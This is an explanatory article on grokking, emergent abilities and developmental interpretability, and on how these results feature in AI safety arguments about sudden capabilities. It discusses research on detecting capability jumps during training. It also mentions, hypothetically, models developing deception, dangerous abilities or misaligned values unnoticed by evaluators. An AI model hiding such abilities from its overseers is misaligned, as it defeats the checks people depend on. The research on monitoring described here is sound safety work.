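# Grokking as evidence in AI safety arguments about sudden capabilities

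## The grokking experiments and their first use in a safety argument, 2021–2022

Grokking is a pattern that appears when researchers train certain neural networks for much longer than usual. The network first memorizes its training examples but does no better than chance on other examples, often for a very long time. If training continues, it then learns the rule behind the examples and gets the others right too. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI presented the finding at a workshop in 2021 and released a paper on it in January 2022. They named it after "grok", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely.

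Safety researchers took up the result within months. They saw it as a small, clear example of an AI system gaining an ability that its earlier scores gave no reason to expect, and they worried that large systems might gain dangerous abilities the same way. People still disagree about how much a tiny network doing arithmetic can support that worry.

### Late generalization in a small network

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, in many small steps. Each step is meant to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error, on the training examples. Researchers keep some examples out of training so that they can tell learning from memorization. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the training examples, and test accuracy is the share on the held-out examples (Power's paper calls it validation accuracy).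 A network that has only memorized the training examples has high training accuracy and low test accuracy. Engineers usually stop training when the test loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, because more steps seem to improve only memorization.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used tasks on which this gap can be very large. Their main example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round after 96, as hours do on a clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number c for which c × y equals x modulo 97. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 97 choices for x and 96 for y, which cannot be zero, so there are 9,312 equations. The researchers used a random half of them for training and the rest for testing.

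The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but it had only two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes after 49 or that the symbols were numbers at all. Its task was therefore to fill in the blanks of a large table, a little like a Sudoku.

Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed before step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the paper's usual batch size of 512 equations, a network goes through the 4,656 training equations about once every nine steps. It therefore learned to answer almost all of them correctly within roughly 110 passes, but needed about 100,000 passes to do the same for the rest of the table.

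Unlike test accuracy, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Anyone following the usual practice would have stopped the run long before grokking occurred, and the discovery seems to have been accidental. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes Power from a conference talk in September 2022: "And then one day, we got lucky," she said, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful." A team member had gone on vacation without stopping a run.

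Researchers use the term "phase change", borrowed loosely from physics, for a rapid change in a network's behaviour or structure during training. Whether the term fits here depends on what counts as rapid. The climb in test accuracy took up most of the million steps, though it looks steep on the paper's logarithmic axis.

### When the delay appears

The million-step run was unusual even within its own paper. Most of the experiments stopped after 100,000 steps and used weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the network's weights. For the million-step run, Power and colleagues left out weight decay and allowed ten times as many steps to show how late generalization can start. Weight decay helped generalization more than any other change to the training method they tried. On one task, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the other changes.

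The amount of training data mattered just as much. For all the operations they studied, generalization typically came late when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves moved together and the delay shrank. People can easily leave out this condition when they retell the result, but it matters a good deal for any comparison with large models.

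Near the minimum amount of training data, small reductions greatly delayed generalization. In one task, S5, the network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. When the training set held 25–30% of the possible equations, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%. If that rate holds across the range, removing five points would make generalization take five to eight times as long. The time needed to memorize the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, tended to fall with less data, so memorization speed gave no indication of how long generalization would take.

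The network failed to generalize on some operations within 100,000 steps. It failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even with 95% of the table in the training set. But the division run also showed very little generalization at step 100,000, though it was trained without weight decay. A flat test score alone at that point could not distinguish a network that would later master the task from one that might never do so.

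Power and colleagues also looked for what might explain grokking. They trained many networks on S5 from different random starting weights until about half had reached high test accuracy, then measured how sharply the loss rose when the weights changed slightly. Networks in flatter regions tended to generalize (rank correlation between sharpness and test accuracy of about −0.80). They offered this as a preliminary hint about the cause, and later researchers have proposed several other explanations.

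The paper makes no safety claim, and it was other people who connected its results to safety. It presents small arithmetic tables, which anyone with a single graphics processor can use, as a convenient testbed for studying why networks with far more parameters than they need generalize at all. Power's remarks in Quanta Magazine are about luck and surprise ("This is weird," she told her audience), and none concern safety.

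### Steinhardt's argument from broken trends

One of those people was Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who contributed to several of the early uses. In September 2021 he, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman published a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They argued that developers will struggle to deploy a model safely if they do not know what it can do, and that recent models often had abilities their designers had not noticed. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had become able to do arithmetic as its size increased, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. The passage includes one sentence on grokking, about a model whose test performance "spontaneously ascends from random chance to perfect generalization". The sentence mentions neither the arithmetic tables nor the size of the network, so a reader who did not check the citation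 could easily have taken it for a finding about large models.

A month later, Steinhardt (2021) also considered whether institutions could respond in time, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He estimated that new abilities take six months to five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. If an ability such as hacking appeared suddenly, there might be too little time to prepare for its misuse. As evidence that abilities can appear suddenly, he noted that GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic emerged over a thirtyfold increase in model size, and that Power's team had obtained "similar capabilities" just by training for longer.

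The similarity is weaker than it sounds. GPT-3 learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Power's network trained only on the table it eventually completed, so it was clear in advance which ability would appear if any did, and only the timing was surprising. An unforeseen ability to hack would be a surprise like GPT-3's arithmetic.

Steinhardt gave the argument its full form in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (January 2022), which started from physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction. Steinhardt identified four changes of this kind in the history of AI. By his estimates, cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and faster hardware made deep networks practical around 2015. In 2020, large language models proved able to do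 new tasks from a few examples in their prompts. The fourth change was grokking, in 2021.

Steinhardt argued that most machine learning researchers forecast by extending measured trends. But one of the trends is that qualitative breaks are becoming more common, so a forecaster who relies on trends alone should expect the trends to fail. He concluded that future systems will fail in strange ways that present ones do not, and that people should start working on these failures before they appear, relying more on conceptual argument than the field usually did.

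Steinhardt's other three examples involved growth in storage, computing power or model size. In grokking, the network and the data stay the same and only the number of training steps increases, which for Steinhardt meant that qualitative change could occur even within the training of a single model. Someone who had extended the test-accuracy curve from step 50,000 would have wrongly predicted scores near chance at step 1,000,000.

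One good example is enough to support the modest claim that extending a trend can fail, and grokking is one. The claim that breaks are coming faster rests on four dates that Steinhardt chose himself, the last two very recent when he wrote. In a footnote he called the list "probably subject to selection bias and recency effects", but he predicted that a carefully curated list would still support his claim and offered to bet on more such transitions. Judging the claim also requires knowing how many abilities arrived gradually over the same years and were therefore left off such lists, a number he did not give. He still did not want to give up on trends altogether, because he thought empirical findings often carry over surprisingly far.

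In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic raised the same worry in research on real language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* covered 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a phase change in which it became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Citing Power's paper, the researchers noted that abilities sometimes form abruptly, so "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly" too. They likened their phase change to grokking because both happen during training, but the two have little else in common. The phase change came early and left a visible bump in the training loss, whereas in grokking the test accuracy rises long after the training accuracy has come close to its ceiling.

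### Training time and scale

Steinhardt's examples mix two kinds of change, as did much of the discussion around them. *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post from the winter of 2021–22, mixes them too. It argues that jumps in the abilities of "GPT-N", meaning future, larger versions of GPT-3, are not a great worry. Under one heading it discusses GPT-3's arithmetic, which improves sharply from smaller models to larger ones, and then grokking, and it says that "these findings" had made safety researchers fear unexpected behaviour in models as they are scaled up.

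Some of the case against worrying was reasonable. A network can grok a task only if its architecture can express the exact rule and training finds it. The post cites an experiment in which a small network failed to learn the rules of Conway's Game of Life from over a million examples, although it could in principle represent them. Other parts were weaker. The author wrote that division was "notably absent" from the grokking paper, but division is the paper's headline experiment. The author also argued that training has no good way to favour simple rules over the countless other functions that fit the same data. Readers replied that weight decay and similar methods do push training towards simpler rules, and the author conceded that the wording had been sloppy.

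The most useful correction came from a reader who pointed out that grokking appears on a plot of performance against training steps, while the language-model results were plots of performance against model size, with each point showing the final score of a different model. The author agreed and admitted conflating the two.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes A(t) for a model's test ability after t training steps and gives grokking as the standard example of a sudden rise in it. Ability also depends on the number of parameters, N, so it can be written A(N, t). Grokking is a late rise in A as t increases with N fixed. An emergent ability, one that is near zero in smaller models and appears in larger ones, is a rise in A as N increases. A sudden rise with more training does not imply a sudden rise with more parameters, or the reverse.

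Sudden improvement during training and sudden improvement with scale could still be connected. Suppose larger networks reach the late rise in accuracy in fewer steps. A developer who trained every network for the same number of steps would then find the small ones at chance and the large ones near perfect, and a change over training time would look like a change with scale. The forum post contains a similar conjecture, that grokking becomes more likely as models get bigger. Checking this would require measuring how the delay varies with network size, but Power and colleagues used only one size.

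The distinction separates two safety problems. A company that tests checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, is relying on A changing smoothly with t, while one that forecasts its next model from smaller ones is relying on A changing smoothly with N. People making the argument today often combine the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that if an ability can appear with a small increase in scale or training time, tests on checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model. Grokking is direct evidence only for the part about training time.

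### Three inferences

The safety argument draws three inferences from grokking, each of which asks more of the evidence than the one before.

1. Flat scores can hide change. Test accuracy can sit near chance while something relevant happens inside the network. Power and colleagues could not show this directly, but a later reverse-engineering of a small network, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), found continuous progress towards the general rule before the jump.

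2. Abilities can arrive with little warning. This does not follow from hidden change alone. Some other measurement might reveal the change in time, or the rise might be slow enough, in the hours or weeks that matter to the people watching, for them to react.

3. Large models may do the same with dangerous abilities. For this to hold, something like grokking has to occur in networks many thousands of times larger, on varied data, and for abilities that nobody set out to train. Power's own results give some reason for doubt, since the delay faded as the training set grew.

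## How sudden the jump was, and the dispute over emergent abilities, 2022–2026

The best-known plot of grokking makes it look faster than it was. Power and colleagues plotted their million-step run on a logarithmic axis, which gives every factor of ten the same width. If such an axis runs from 1 to 1,000,000, the steps after 100,000 fill only the last sixth of it, so the climb in test accuracy looks abrupt. Yet those steps make up 90% of the training. Testing the network every 10,000 steps would have produced about ninety scores during the climb.

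This run is a good example of late learning, but the learning was not very sudden. Grokking can be much quicker, most often when researchers use weight decay. The best-understood case is one of the quick ones.

### Inside a network that grokked

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training examples. They then worked out how the network did the addition by searching its trained weights for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.

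The circuit treats numbers as rotations. In the simplest version, it works like a dial with 113 marks. To add 60 and 70, the dial turns by 60 marks and then by 70. The total is 130, and since 113 marks make a full turn, the dial ends up at mark 17, which is the right answer modulo 113. The network converts a and b into the angles w × a and w × b, where w is a whole number of 113ths of a full turn, and combines them. Then, for each possible answer c, it turns back by w × c and computes cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is 1 for the right c, because the turns cancel exactly, and smaller for every other c.

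With a single value of w, the runners-up would score about 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network used five values and added up the cosines, which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed any one of these five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five at the end of training, the loss fell by 70%.

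Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could go back through the training run and check how much of the circuit was already there. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while an ability forms:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output keeps everything except those five. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so losing five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network begins to use the circuit even for examples it has memorized.

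In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network memorized the training data. Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss and test loss were flat, so learning seemed to have stopped. But restricted loss had begun to fall, excluded loss was rising and the weights were shrinking. The researchers call this phase circuit formation and think that weight decay drove it, since the circuit needs smaller weights than a memorized table. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the last phase, cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

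The jump therefore came near the end of the process. The circuit had formed well before it, but what remained of memorization had apparently been outweighing the circuit's answers on unseen pairs. The first of the three inferences holds for this network, at least, because the test score stayed flat while the network changed steadily for 8,000 epochs.

The result is much less useful for warning of a jump in advance. The researchers knew what to measure because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network, and a network that starts from different random weights can learn different frequencies. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Restricted loss was falling thousands of epochs beforehand, but the theory doesn't specify how low it must fall before the jump.

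### Many small jumps

The paper also distinguishes grokking's delay from its suddenness, which people tend to conflate. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, as it had for Power's team, but training loss and test loss still fell sharply, now together, some way into training. The delay comes from scarce data, so the sharp fall, which matters more for the safety argument, must have some other cause.

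Nanda proposed in 2022 that phase changes happen because a circuit with several parts is of little use until all of them are roughly in place. Training therefore improves each part slowly at first, then faster as the others develop. If large models are mostly made of such circuits, phase changes should occur throughout their training, and a smooth loss curve would be the sum of many small ones at different times. For example, if a model gained a thousand skills suddenly but at different times, and each accounted for a thousandth of the total fall in loss, nobody could pick out a single one from the curve. Nanda marked the idea as speculation, and most of his evidence came from toy tasks.

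Some later evidence came from models trained on ordinary text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on small tasks such as continuing a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. In their examples, the probability a model assigned to the correct next word stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Late in training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, so a jump there took less than 1% of the training. The jump came at different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it did not occur at all.

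The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a transformer uses for its next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing ability.

This is what Nanda's conjecture predicts for single skills, though the study covers only a few and does not show that they add up to the whole loss curve. A plot of probability can also exaggerate a jump. If the probability of the right word rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model has improved a great deal, but the line still looks flat.

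The study also found that larger models acquired these abilities earlier on average. In early discussions of grokking, this link between training time and scale was only a guess.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Most of the public argument has been about emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as models get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples from language models in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that 450 researchers had found the same pattern in some of the 204 tasks in the BIG-bench benchmark, though performance on most tasks improved smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3 could not reliably add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters could. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues described such jumps as unpredictable and said that they should inform the discussion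 of AI risk.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. The usual score for addition gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they gave credit for each correct digit, the improvement became gradual. They also pointed to small test sets. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, and so will a model ten times worse.

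When a model improves steadily at each step of a task, its score for the whole task can stay low and then climb steeply. If a task has k steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p to the power k. For ten steps, a p of 0.8 gives 11%, 0.9 gives 35% and 0.99 gives 90%.

The jump in grokking is harder to explain as an effect of the metric. Schaeffer's usual remedy is to replace accuracy with a continuous measure such as loss, but in Nanda's network the test loss itself was flat for thousands of epochs and then dropped. The researchers found gradual progress only when they examined the network's internals. Schaeffer's argument is about scale and scoring, so it does not rule out a jump over training time.

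The following year, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng cited the Stanford result as a reason to expect deception and other harmful abilities to grow gradually. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he made the same point about multiplied probabilities using a ten-digit combination lock, where the chance of getting each digit right rises gradually. He expected gradual growth to leave "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" as long as people kept testing and monitoring their systems.

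Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, had already used the same arithmetic to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. His essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump rises smoothly, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and sometimes clearing the hurdle is what matters. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long chain of steps in which one mistake can ruin the rest, so an all-or-nothing score is the appropriate measure for them. Wei made a similar reply about arithmetic, where people want the right answer and have little use for one with only most of its digits correct.

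Ng and Barak agree on the mathematics but differ on whether evaluators will be tracking the right measure. Ng's digits are easy to score one at a time because everybody knows what they are. Barak argues that for many real tasks nobody knows how to split the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before a model has done it. An evaluator who cannot list the ten steps sees only the success rate on the whole task rise from 11% to 35% to 90%.

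Success rates can also climb without better training. Suppose an agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 learns to notice its failures and can retry each failed step once. Its chance of success per step rises to 0.96, and its chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 11% to about 66%. This is a simplified case, since real errors are often related and hard to notice, but it makes Ng's "plenty of time" look optimistic for long tasks. His argument is stronger for abilities that testers can break into parts, and for those it is a good reason to score the parts.

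### Luck between training runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a third account of the jumps, which fits neither side very well, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They noticed that most plots of ability against size show only one training run per size. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points on additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit additions. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful runs tended to grow gradually with size. A plot with one run per size can therefore jump simply because one model landed in the lower group and the next in the upper one. The same experiment produced a fairly smooth line with other starting points.

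The split did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single symbol of the answer. They saw something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They reset parts of the 500-million-parameter version and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the right format. At 10% the runs split into failures and successes, and above 20% all 80 performed at about chance level or better. A model three times as large reached that level consistently at 10%.

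A company will probably train its largest model only once, so for many abilities even a perfect forecast would give only the odds that the model gains them, and it could gain one despite low odds. But the first successes appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. A few successes among many runs of smaller models could therefore be an early sign that an ability is within reach, which a single run at each size would usually miss.

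### Forecasting a jump from its parts

Forecasting within a single training run has come further. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether a known internal precursor could give early warning that a transformer was about to learn copying, which means recognizing a repeated sequence and predicting that it will continue as before. The precursor is a component that looks one symbol back, which a transformer needs before it can copy. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and different starting weights, and they learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The precursor formed a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the run, and predicted almost perfectly which networks would learn early and which late (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on training loss ranked them equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, when the jump was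 almost under way.

Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new networks. The jump fell within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule also produced no false alarms in runs where Howe had made copying impossible to learn.

But false alarms were easy to produce. In a language where looking one symbol back was useful in itself, the precursor appeared in all ten runs that could never learn to copy. These false alarms stopped only after Howe added a second condition, an early sign of copying in the network's behaviour. Changes to the training method also made the warnings less reliable. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, more than doubled the gap between precursor and jump. In grokking networks that classified handwritten digits, one forecaster gave a median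 of 10,400 steps' warning on ordinary runs but lost its advantage when the training method changed.

These results answer the complaint in Nanda's paper that nobody could predict the timing, at least for small models and abilities whose parts researchers have already identified. They also qualify the second inference, because a sudden jump in an ability's test score can still follow a detectable warning sign, provided that someone knows which part forms first and has checked that it does not form for other reasons. Steinhardt worried about abilities that nobody had thought to look for, and nobody has identified the parts of those.

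### A regular trend over irregular skills

The overall record of AI progress looks so regular that it might seem to settle the whole dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated the plot with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Simply extending the earlier trend would have produced a good forecast.

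That success concerns an average over many tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. With that many tasks, a model that goes from never solving one of them to always solving it raises its average success rate by less than half a percentage point, so hundreds of abrupt gains at different times would produce much the same line as hundreds of gradual ones. Each point on the line is a different finished model, so the trend doesn't show what happened during any model's training.

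Even the regularity depends partly on the units. Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with human time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic plot.

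The trend is also best established for tasks with checkable answers. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. That result does not show how close the designs came to being useful, and therefore how soon a model might produce a useful one.

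## Detecting changes during training: developmental interpretability, 2023–2026

Howe could warn that a network was about to learn copying because researchers already knew which of its parts forms first. For most abilities, nobody knows this. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme that might detect changes in a network's structure during training without researchers knowing in advance what those changes would be.

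### The 2023 proposal

Most interpretability research studies networks that have already been trained. Hoogland and his co-authors wanted to follow a network through training, as a developmental biologist follows an embryo. They hoped to detect when its structure changes, find the weights involved and work out how the new structure relates to the rest. Evaluators would then know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could also intervene, or stop the run, when a dangerous ability or misaligned values began to form.

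Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to make them a good way to organize the research. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, commented that this understated the idea's importance. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so an outside observer can extrapolate its behaviour. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which in his view makes transitions the most important moments to detect. This is close to Steinhardt's argument about broken trends, applied to a single training run.

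Nanda's network fits only half of Wentworth's argument. Extrapolation did fail at the jump, but slow change is easy to follow only if someone measures what is changing. The circuit was forming for 8,000 epochs before the jump, and during that time an outside observer would have seen only a flat score.

Grokking had a small part in the proposal, whose two main motivating examples were induction heads and *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of tiny networks that store more features than they have dimensions. It came in indirectly, through Nanda's conjecture that phase changes are everywhere, and then in the comments, where Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that training and test scores lag behind a transition and that measures from singular learning theory seemed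 to detect it sooner. He did not know whether that would be soon enough to observe the structure as it started to form.

An induction head is a component that does the kind of copying Howe studied. After "A B C A B", it predicts C. It depends on Howe's precursor, the component in an earlier layer that looks one word back. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that Olsson's team also tested whether this caused the models to get better at using earlier text. When they built the precursor's function into the architecture, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. Few other examples offer causal evidence this good, and this one comes from models trained on ordinary text.

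### Why singular learning theory predicts sudden changes

Singular learning theory gave Hoogland and his co-authors a reason to expect sudden changes. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and revises these probabilities as examples come in. Many settings are versions of the same solution, so what counts is the total probability of a region of similar settings. Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, derived a formula for the "free energy" F of a region:

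F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss of the region's best setting, λ is the local learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest F has the highest probability.

The coefficient λ measures a model's complexity by how precisely its weights must be set. Suppose we accept every nearby setting whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest loss. If we halve the margin, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ. A low λ means many nearby settings do almost equally well. In a model where every parameter matters independently, λ is half the number of parameters. It is usually lower in neural networks, because many different settings give the same behaviour.

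In an invented example, solution A is simple but less accurate (L = 0.05, λ = 20), and solution B is complex but more accurate (L = 0.01, λ = 60).

| Examples (n) | F for A | F for B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 420 | 561 | A |
| 9,118 | 638 | 638 | neither |
| 20,000 | 1,198 | 794 | B |

B's advantage from lower loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for its complexity grows only with log n, so B must eventually become more probable than A. This switch is a phase transition in the theory's strict sense, and it is abrupt because a region's probability is proportional to e to the power −F. At 9,000 examples A is about 67 times as probable as B, and at 9,250 B is about 110 times as probable as A, although neither solution has changed.

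This is harder to apply to grokking. The example depends on n increasing, but in grokking the data are fixed. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also follows a single path through the possible weights, whereas the theory describes a distribution over them. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single particle. They still conjectured that most phase changes observed during training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the shape of the loss governs both.

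The other difficulty is that in grokking both solutions already fit the training data, with L close to zero, so only complexity can separate them. Suppose the memorized table has a λ of 60 and the general rule a λ of 20, with 5,000 training examples. Then F is 511 for the table and 170 for the rule throughout training. The formula favours the rule by the same margin during the whole plateau, so it cannot explain the delay.

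Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, use singular learning theory only to work out which solution is preferred, and rely on measurements to study when training reaches it. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tries to predict the timing too, using a hypothesis from chemistry that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Its test on modular arithmetic used only the 168 of 500 runs that grokked, so even a good fit would predict the timing only for networks we already know will grok.

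### Measurements of the local learning coefficient

The exact value of λ is unknown for most real networks, so researchers estimate it. They nudge the weights at random around their current values, keep them from drifting far, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate.

The method separates memorizing from generalizing. Panickssery and Vaintrob tested it on modular addition at a hackathon in October 2023 and reported the results in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023). For networks that had learned the rule, the estimated learning coefficient was about 8p, where p is the modulus. For networks that had memorized a table of random answers, it grew roughly with p², and for small tables it was close to the number of memorized entries, apart from a constant offset. With p = 23, these patterns give about 184 for the rule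 and 420 for the table. The estimate also followed the test loss during training, although it used only the training examples.

This last property could be very valuable for safety, because evaluators often have no test for an ability they did not expect. Cullen and colleagues found the same thing in a different network, over 100 random starting points: their estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. But an ordinary measure of the loss's curvature rose and fell with it until accuracy levelled off, so the more elaborate measure added little for timing the jump. The final estimate also grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalized. Panickssery and Vaintrob had seen only a slight increase with size. Until someone explains the difference, no particular value of λ can indicate that a network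 has found the general rule.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the method to a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide its training into five stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, and then common longer phrases. It next developed components that look one word back, then induction heads, and it stabilized in the last stage. The measure isn't defined in terms of phrases or induction heads, so it is encouraging that most stages matched changes that other tests could identify. But the researchers needed those tests to identify what changed in each stage, and they located the plateaus by smoothing the curve of a completed run.

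A refined version can also help find where a change takes place. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the complexity of individual attention heads, the components that carry out attention. The estimates for heads with the same job followed similar curves over training. Heads that memorized many phrases ended with higher values than those that followed a simple procedure, such as matching brackets. Two induction heads looked nearly identical when the estimates used general writing but differed when they used computer code, and one turned out to be more involved with the patterns common in code.

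These estimates assume that the weights are already at a local minimum of the loss, which is usually not true during training. Wang and colleagues could not guarantee that the values were accurate for transformers, but they had some reason to trust the estimates' ranking of different heads.

Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a nonprofit set up to pursue the programme. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *38.2*, Hoogland said Timaeus wanted to scale its tools up to frontier models as quickly as possible. A Timaeus announcement on Murfet's Alignment Forum page reports that key techniques now work on "models with billions of parameters". Running an estimate on a model of that size is much easier than explaining what changed inside it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the head-by-head analysis takes a lot of compute, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models.

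The same review notes that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished network, choose a measure and then apply it to saved checkpoints. The review finds no case of anyone using the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Howe's forecasts on new networks are a partial exception to the reliance on retrospective evidence, but they relied on a known precursor.

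### Early warnings of grokking

Several researchers have looked for other signals that grokking is about to happen. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) is unusual in reporting false alarms as well as lead times. They tracked the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the right answers on 100 training examples of modular addition. They fitted a linear model to the changes in these probabilities over short stretches of training, and treated a poor fit as a sign of a transition. They raised an alarm when the error of the fit exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive stretches.

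In a test on 17 new runs, five of which grokked, the rule detected grokking in four of the five, a median of 1,068 steps before it happened, but gave false alarms in six of the other 12. A more sensitive rule detected all five and gave 11 false alarms. A stricter one gave three false alarms and missed three of the five. On another set of runs, the original rule detected no grokking.

Four of the ten alarms were therefore right, in a sample where almost a third of the runs grokked. If only one run in a hundred grokked, the same error rates would produce about 62 false alarms for every correct one. A warning system for rare, dangerous abilities would need to be much more accurate, or its alarms would need to be easy to check.

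In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updated a network's weights on one small batch of examples and then on another, and compared the result with that of making the same updates in reverse order. A large difference indicates that the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu tried this on two tasks besides modular arithmetic: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The difference rose before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on brackets and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on commands. Xu could not measure a lead in the remaining run.

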